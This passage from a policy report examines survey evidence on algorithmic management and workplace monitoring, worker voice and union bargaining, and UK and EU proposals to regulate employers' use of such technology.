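Digit's later study of the employer data also covers workers, but it examines their pay rather than their autonomy or wellbeing. Schulz and colleagues combined the employer survey with an online survey of 6,000 UK workers and found that those who used AI more often tended to earn more. They could not link workers to their own employers, so they used averages for employers of a similar size in the same industry and region. The study also measures how often people use AI, not how far software manages them.

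In the AIM-WORK data, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that monitoring and algorithmic management were only weakly related to autonomy and stress. The number of forms of monitoring a worker faced had a correlation of −0.07 with autonomy and 0.04 with stress, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. For algorithmic management, the correlations were −0.05 and 0.01. Each accounts for less than 1% of the differences between workers in autonomy or stress. Monitoring of time, taken separately, was also only weakly related to autonomy, which fits Digit's finding that tracking apps made little difference to control over working hours.

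These averages cover some very mild practices. A nurse whose computer-generated rota replaced a handwritten one counts as algorithmically managed, and may not mind. The results are worse for certain combinations of practices. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues distinguish physical monitoring (for example by cameras or vehicle trackers), monitoring of computer activity, algorithmic direction and algorithmic evaluation. About 2% of workers were subject to all four. Their stress was about 0.21 standard deviations above average and their autonomy about 0.27 below. These differences are noticeable but not enormous. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical worker in this group would be more stressed than about 58% of workers and have less autonomy than about 60%.

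A further 7% combined physical monitoring with algorithmic direction, a pattern typical of transport and industry, and most of them also had above-average stress. Another 9%, mostly in office work, combined monitoring of computer activity with algorithmic evaluation. Most of this group had slightly less stress than average, which is surprising given how intrusive these practices sound.

Pay may be part of the explanation. Most of the office group earned more than average, while the workers subject to all four practices earned much less. Higher pay may make up for some of the discomfort of monitoring, much as security and status seem to have done for the microfinance workers in India. The nature of the job matters too. About 60% of heavy truck and lorry drivers reported that their employer tracked their vehicle, and physical monitoring was more common among people who worked long hours or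 at night. A driver's stress may come more from night shifts than from being tracked. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues say that their analysis cannot establish causes and differences between sectors and occupations may affect the results.

Intensive combinations are much more common in platform work. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* reports that 43% of respondents in a survey of online platform workers were under "comprehensive control", which combines close surveillance, game-like rewards, little choice of tasks and penalties for poor performance. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2% from AIM-WORK, which uses different categories, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

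Hilde Nagell's survey of Norwegian workers had more negative findings about ordinary workplaces than AIM-WORK. According to a summary by FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democratic parties, Nagell linked algorithmic management to lower autonomy, heavier workloads, less job satisfaction and more stress. These are also associations, and the summary does not say how strong they are. Nagell also found that whether the harms occurred seemed to depend particularly on workplace conditions. FEPS also covers a Finnish study in which under half of those surveyed were happy with how their employer communicated or believed they had a say in how it used algorithms.

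## Worker voice, trade unions and the law

Worker voice means the ways workers influence their employer's decisions. Some give workers much more power than others.

An employer that plans to introduce monitoring, such as scanners that time warehouse staff, can inform workers, consult them or negotiate with their union. An employer that only informs workers tells them what it has decided. One that consults them asks for their views first and may change its plans, but still makes the decision alone. In collective bargaining, a union negotiates for the workers, and the two sides try to reach an agreement, for instance on how long a pallet should take. An employer that agrees to negotiate with a union in this way "recognises" it. Workers can also protest, by striking or by refusing to use the scanners. Protest is particularly important for delivery riders and other platform workers, who often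 have no recognised union, and Digit keeps a public index of their protests.

### What employers told Digit

Digit's employer survey asked managers how far they involved employees in six kinds of decision. The table gives the percentages that Stuart and colleagues report. The last two columns show the shares of digital adopters and non-adopters that consulted or negotiated.

| Decision | Not involved | Informed | Consulted or negotiated | Adopters | Non-adopters |
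|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and skills | 13 | 32 | 55 | 60 | 53 |
| Working time | 23 | 30 | 48 | 52 | 46 |
| Pay | 26 | 39 | 35 | 42 | 31 |
| Recruitment and selection | 39 | 30 | 31 | 37 | 28 |
| Use of data | 44 | 30 | 26 | 33 | 23 |
| Investment in technology | 51 | 23 | 26 | 34 | 21 |

Employees had the least say in the two decisions that matter most for algorithmic management. Half of employers did not involve them in decisions about investing in technology, and 44% did not involve them in decisions about using data, including data on employees' performance.

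The survey put consulting and negotiating in one category, and most employers in that category were probably consulting rather than negotiating. On pay, 35% of employers said they consulted or negotiated, but only just over 1% said collective bargaining determined pay. A trade union was recognised by 7% of employers, and other employee representatives by 11%. Nearly half of the employers that recognised a union also recognised other representatives, so about 15% had at least one of the two. The share of workers with a representative is probably higher, since most employers in the survey are small.

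Managers may also overestimate how much they tell their staff. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution calling for new law, cites an EU survey in which more than half of employers and managers said they had informed workers about the digital technologies in use. Fewer than half of workers said their employer had done so, and only 18% had received a detailed explanation.

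Digital adopters consulted or negotiated more often than other employers on every subject, and the gap was widest for investment in technology (34% against 21%). Involving employees may be one way to introduce technology successfully, as Stuart and colleagues suggest, but these figures do not show it. Employers that have bought no new technology have had less to consult about, so adoption may lead to consultation rather than the reverse. Firm size could also explain part of the gap. About half of firms with more than 100 employees were adopters, compared with a third of small firms, and larger firms tend to have more formal ways of consulting staff.

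Adopters also consulted more about pay and recruitment, which suggests a general difference in how they manage people. They were not significantly more likely to recognise a union (8% did, compared with 7% of non-adopters). Because adopting only means investing, the comparison cannot show whether firms that consulted ended up with better systems.

### What Rolf advises unions to ask for

In the report for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and UNI Europa, Rolf gives union negotiators a list of things to ask for at each stage of a system's life. The list draws on earlier guides by unions.

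Before anyone proposes a new system, unions and management should audit the algorithmic systems already in use, and management should keep an up-to-date list of them. This is sensible because scoring functions often arrive in software that a firm already owns. The two sides should also agree which systems are "high-risk", meaning those that could make work worse, endanger workers or compromise personal data. Rolf would rule out some technologies altogether, including emotion recognition and invasive use of workers' webcams.

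An employer considering a purchase should explain why it wants the product and how the product would share data with existing systems. Staff should have a say in which tasks the software could usefully take over. Their representatives should get time and money for outside technical advice, so they can study the manuals and question the vendor's sales staff before the employer signs anything. Rolf would reject any system that passes workers' data to third parties, and prefers systems that store data on site.

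While introducing the system, the employer should keep consulting staff about how their work is changing and discuss any problems, even technical ones, with negotiators. Rolf wants a human "in command" of the system, not merely "in the loop", with clear management responsibility for each decision. A supervisor who approves whatever the software recommends would presumably not meet this standard.

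Afterwards, union representatives should have regular access to the system, even if nobody has complained, so that they can check for "function creep". This is when an employer extends a system to new uses, as the GMB feared might happen with safety cameras in lorries. If something goes wrong, management should first assume that the system, not the worker, is at fault. In the earlier warehouse example, the manager would have to look for causes such as the broken-down truck before blaming the worker for the 80% score.

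The advice is practical but demanding for union representatives, many of whom have never read a software manual for work. It also depends on employers being willing to share information. Rolf accepts that it requires strong workplace organisation, which staff at most British employers do not have.

### What unions have won so far

Few of UNI Europa's affiliates had agreements on AI in 2023, when Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues surveyed them for *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*. The study is a companion to Rolf's report but is not by Digit. Of 90 responses, 20% reported an agreement that addressed AI, 69% reported none and 11% did not know of any. The true share with an agreement is probably lower, because unions that had one had more reason to answer. Brunnerová and colleagues also examined 31 agreements, most of which referred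 to technology only in general terms.

In Britain, the GMB union and the parcel company Hermes agreed in 2019 to change the automated system that paid the company's couriers. The system had to pay at least the minimum wage, and to pay bonuses promptly without couriers having to claim them. Couriers also gained a way to contest decisions made by the technology, and the union could carry out safety assessments after incidents. The agreement covered only part of the company's algorithmic management. At Royal Mail, the Communication Workers Union won a commitment to keep human decision-making central and protection for existing pay and hours when the company introduced new procedures. That deal followed almost a year of disputes, so bargaining and protest can be parts of the same process.

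The Hermes agreement shows what bargaining can do better than law. Workers and managers who know the job can settle details that no parliament could sensibly decide, such as how a parcel company should calculate its couriers' bonuses or how long it should take to shelve a pallet in a particular warehouse. They can also revise these terms when the software changes.

However, an agreement protects only the workers it covers. A law can also protect workers who have no union, and it can give unions the information they need to bargain. Spain's Riders' Law of 2021, which unions, employers' organisations and the government negotiated together, requires companies to tell workers' representatives about the criteria and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. The law doesn't specify what those rules should be.

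### Does voice change the results?

*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports an OECD experiment in three German firms, which found that consulting workers improved job quality while preserving productivity gains. The experiment is more useful evidence about causes than Digit's comparison of adopters and non-adopters, and it suggests that employers can listen to staff without giving up efficiency.

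But the experiment covered only three firms, and Germany is an unusual place to test the idea. German works councils, which employees elect, have legal rights over the introduction of technology that monitors staff, so managers and workers there may be better at this kind of discussion than their British counterparts. Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment in an article that argues for bargaining, on the grounds that hearing about a system shortly before installation gives workers no real influence. Their argument is reasonable, but the experiment concerned consultation and does not show that bargaining works better than good consultation.

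The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a Digit partner, published *Governing the Innovation Ecosystem* in September 2026. The report, which is not a Digit publication, uses a survey of more than 5,000 working adults in the UK to examine who benefits from new technology and who bears the risks.

Workers who believed they had stronger rights were more likely to have technology that helped them and left them plenty of discretion, and less likely to experience some forms of monitoring and algorithmic control. Workers with access to a union tended to believe they had stronger rights. Other kinds of worker voice, such as staff forums without a union, did not necessarily protect workers from harmful uses of technology. IFOW concludes that workers need bargaining power as well as participation, and recommends a legal right to bargain collectively over AI at work.

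These are associations, and the type of job could explain much of them. Perceived rights varied with pay, training and occupational grade, and people in higher-level jobs were also more likely to have technology that left them discretion. A solicitor, for example, may know her rights and use software as she likes because of her job. The link between unions and perceived rights also doesn't show that unions affect monitoring, since a union might make its members more confident without changing what the employer's software records.

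The OECD and IFOW findings seem to conflict, since consultation improved jobs in Germany while non-union voice offered little reliable protection in Britain. The results may differ because German employers consult representatives with legal powers, whereas a British staff forum can usually only give an opinion. If so, whether the employer can safely ignore the representatives matters more than whether they belong to a union.

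### Britain's consultation on monitoring

In its Plan to Make Work Pay, the British government committed to making surveillance technology subject to consultation and negotiation, "with a view to agreement" by unions or, where there is no union, elected staff representatives. In September 2025, the minister Lord Leong repeated the commitment to consultation and negotiation (Parallel Parliament, *Employment*, 2025).

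The UK government's consultation paper *Make Work Pay* (2026) covers digital tools that employers use to collect, track or analyse information about workers, or to make decisions based on it. These include tools for digital monitoring and algorithmic management, with or without AI. The government asked for views from 8 July to 30 September 2026 on how to proceed, and on whether to regulate at all. The paper presents worker voice as a way to find risks early, improve the design of systems and build trust. It also states the government's ambition for Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

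The government is considering three options, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘Consult first’ duty considered for use of employee monitoring tech*. It could publish guidance, introduce a statutory code of practice along with guidance, or require employers to consult unions or elected representatives before using monitoring technology. It did not name a preferred option. BDBF's *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies* explains that, under the third option, employers that failed to consult could face protective awards. In British employment law, these are payments that a tribunal orders an employer to make to the affected workers.

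Guidance alone would fall well short of the original promise, because an employer could ignore it. A code would carry more weight but would still give workers no direct right to negotiate. Under a duty to consult, an employer could listen to workers and install the system anyway, unless the law also required serious negotiation.

*Make Work Pay*, the response from the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, quotes the government's commitment in full, including an assurance that new rules would not override existing collective agreements on surveillance. The TUC argues that employers introduce monitoring without the necessary consultation and negotiation, which undermines trust and wastes workers' expertise. It cites a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70% had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The survey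 is old and covers only one union's members, but Digit's figures from managers are consistent with it.

The law firm Birketts notes that the government acknowledges existing protections in data protection, equality, employment, human rights and health and safety law, so employers can object that the law already covers much of this. The government says that employers do not always understand these rules or apply them consistently. Clearer guidance might deal with that problem, but it would not give workers more influence.

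Cost is a more serious objection, especially for small firms. The government's definition includes tools that record attendance, so a café with ten staff might have to consult before installing a digital time clock. If Digit's figures still hold, about 85% of employers with ten or more staff have no recognised representatives, and many of them would need to arrange an election first.

A size threshold would greatly reduce the burden. On the rough estimate given earlier, applying the duty only to firms with 250 or more staff would spare about 98% of employers but still cover around two-thirds of workers. It would leave out people at smaller firms, who are probably the least likely to have a union. Another possibility is to exempt simple record-keeping and require consultation only when software affects pay, discipline or how work is allocated.

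### Rights for platform workers in the EU

EU law now gives platform workers stronger rights than most other workers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, into national law. The directive entitles platform workers to information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a way to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). An Uber driver in the EU should therefore be able to find out much more about these systems than the drivers Lee and colleagues interviewed in 2015.

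The directive also creates what the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* calls a "rebuttable presumption of employment". When the presumption applies, a platform has to prove that a worker is not an employee. Employment status matters for voice because many rights to representation depend on it. In Britain, which the directive does not cover, the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that Deliveroo riders could not use the legal procedure for compulsory union recognition, partly because they were free to send substitutes. Riders in that position can still protest, and an employer can still choose to negotiate, as Hermes did, but they cannot legally force it to.

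The new rights will not help anyone until governments put them into effect. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) urged member states to adopt the necessary laws urgently, and the Commission made a similar appeal on the day of the deadline.

### Extending those rights to other workers

The directive's rules on algorithmic management apply only to platform work. Unlike a courier for a delivery app, a picker in a supermarket's warehouse cannot use them to ask for a human to review an automated decision.

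Other EU laws fill only part of the gap. The AI Act treats certain AI systems for managing workers as high-risk, but Aloisi and De Stefano point out that it doesn't cover tools outside its definition of AI. The software that counts sick days and schedules a review meeting could be one of these. Aloisi and De Stefano also note that an employer can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. Rolf adds that data protection laws protect individuals' privacy, whereas employers gain much of their advantage by combining data about the whole workforce.

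In its resolution of 17 December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for all workers. Under its recommendations, employers would have to explain in writing what their systems do, what data they use and how they affect working conditions. They would have to consult before introducing or updating a system that directly affects pay, evaluation, working arrangements, task allocation or working time. If updates were not included, an employer could add a scoring function to existing software without consulting anyone.

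Parliament also wants to ban some practices, such as processing data on workers' emotions, tracking them off duty and predicting whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union. Humans would always have to make decisions on hiring, dismissal, discipline and changes in pay. The people overseeing a system would need the training and authority to override it, because otherwise a manager could claim to have made a decision after spending a few seconds approving a list. Workers could also demand an explanation of decisions that affect the essential parts of their jobs.

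These proposals would give workers a right to be informed and consulted, but employers would not need their agreement. Rolf's report endorses a stronger demand from the European Trade Union Confederation, under which employers would have to negotiate with workers' representatives and get their agreement before using applications that monitor workers. Parliament's resolution also notes that 64% of small and medium-sized firms see regulation or administrative burdens as their biggest problem, and asks the Commission to test how any proposal would affect such firms and competitiveness before making it.

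According to Agence Europe, the Commission has since promised to respond with a legislative act, subject to the results of its consultation with unions and employers. It plans to address the subject in the Quality Jobs Act, a package that also covers areas such as health and safety and subcontracting. The first stage of consultation drew responses from 12 trade unions and 22 employers' organisations, and the second ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). In August, Angene (2026) wrote in *The EU Quality Jobs Act* that it was still unclear whether the Commission would propose new measures in every area. Italian Network's *LAVORO/SICUREZZA SOC* (2026) reports that the European Trade Union Confederation wants binding rules based on human control and considers the Commission's ideas too weak.

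At the end of November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the act in early December, which would only make it a formal proposal. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text. Governments would probably then need time to write it into national law, which took more than two years for the Platform Work Directive.
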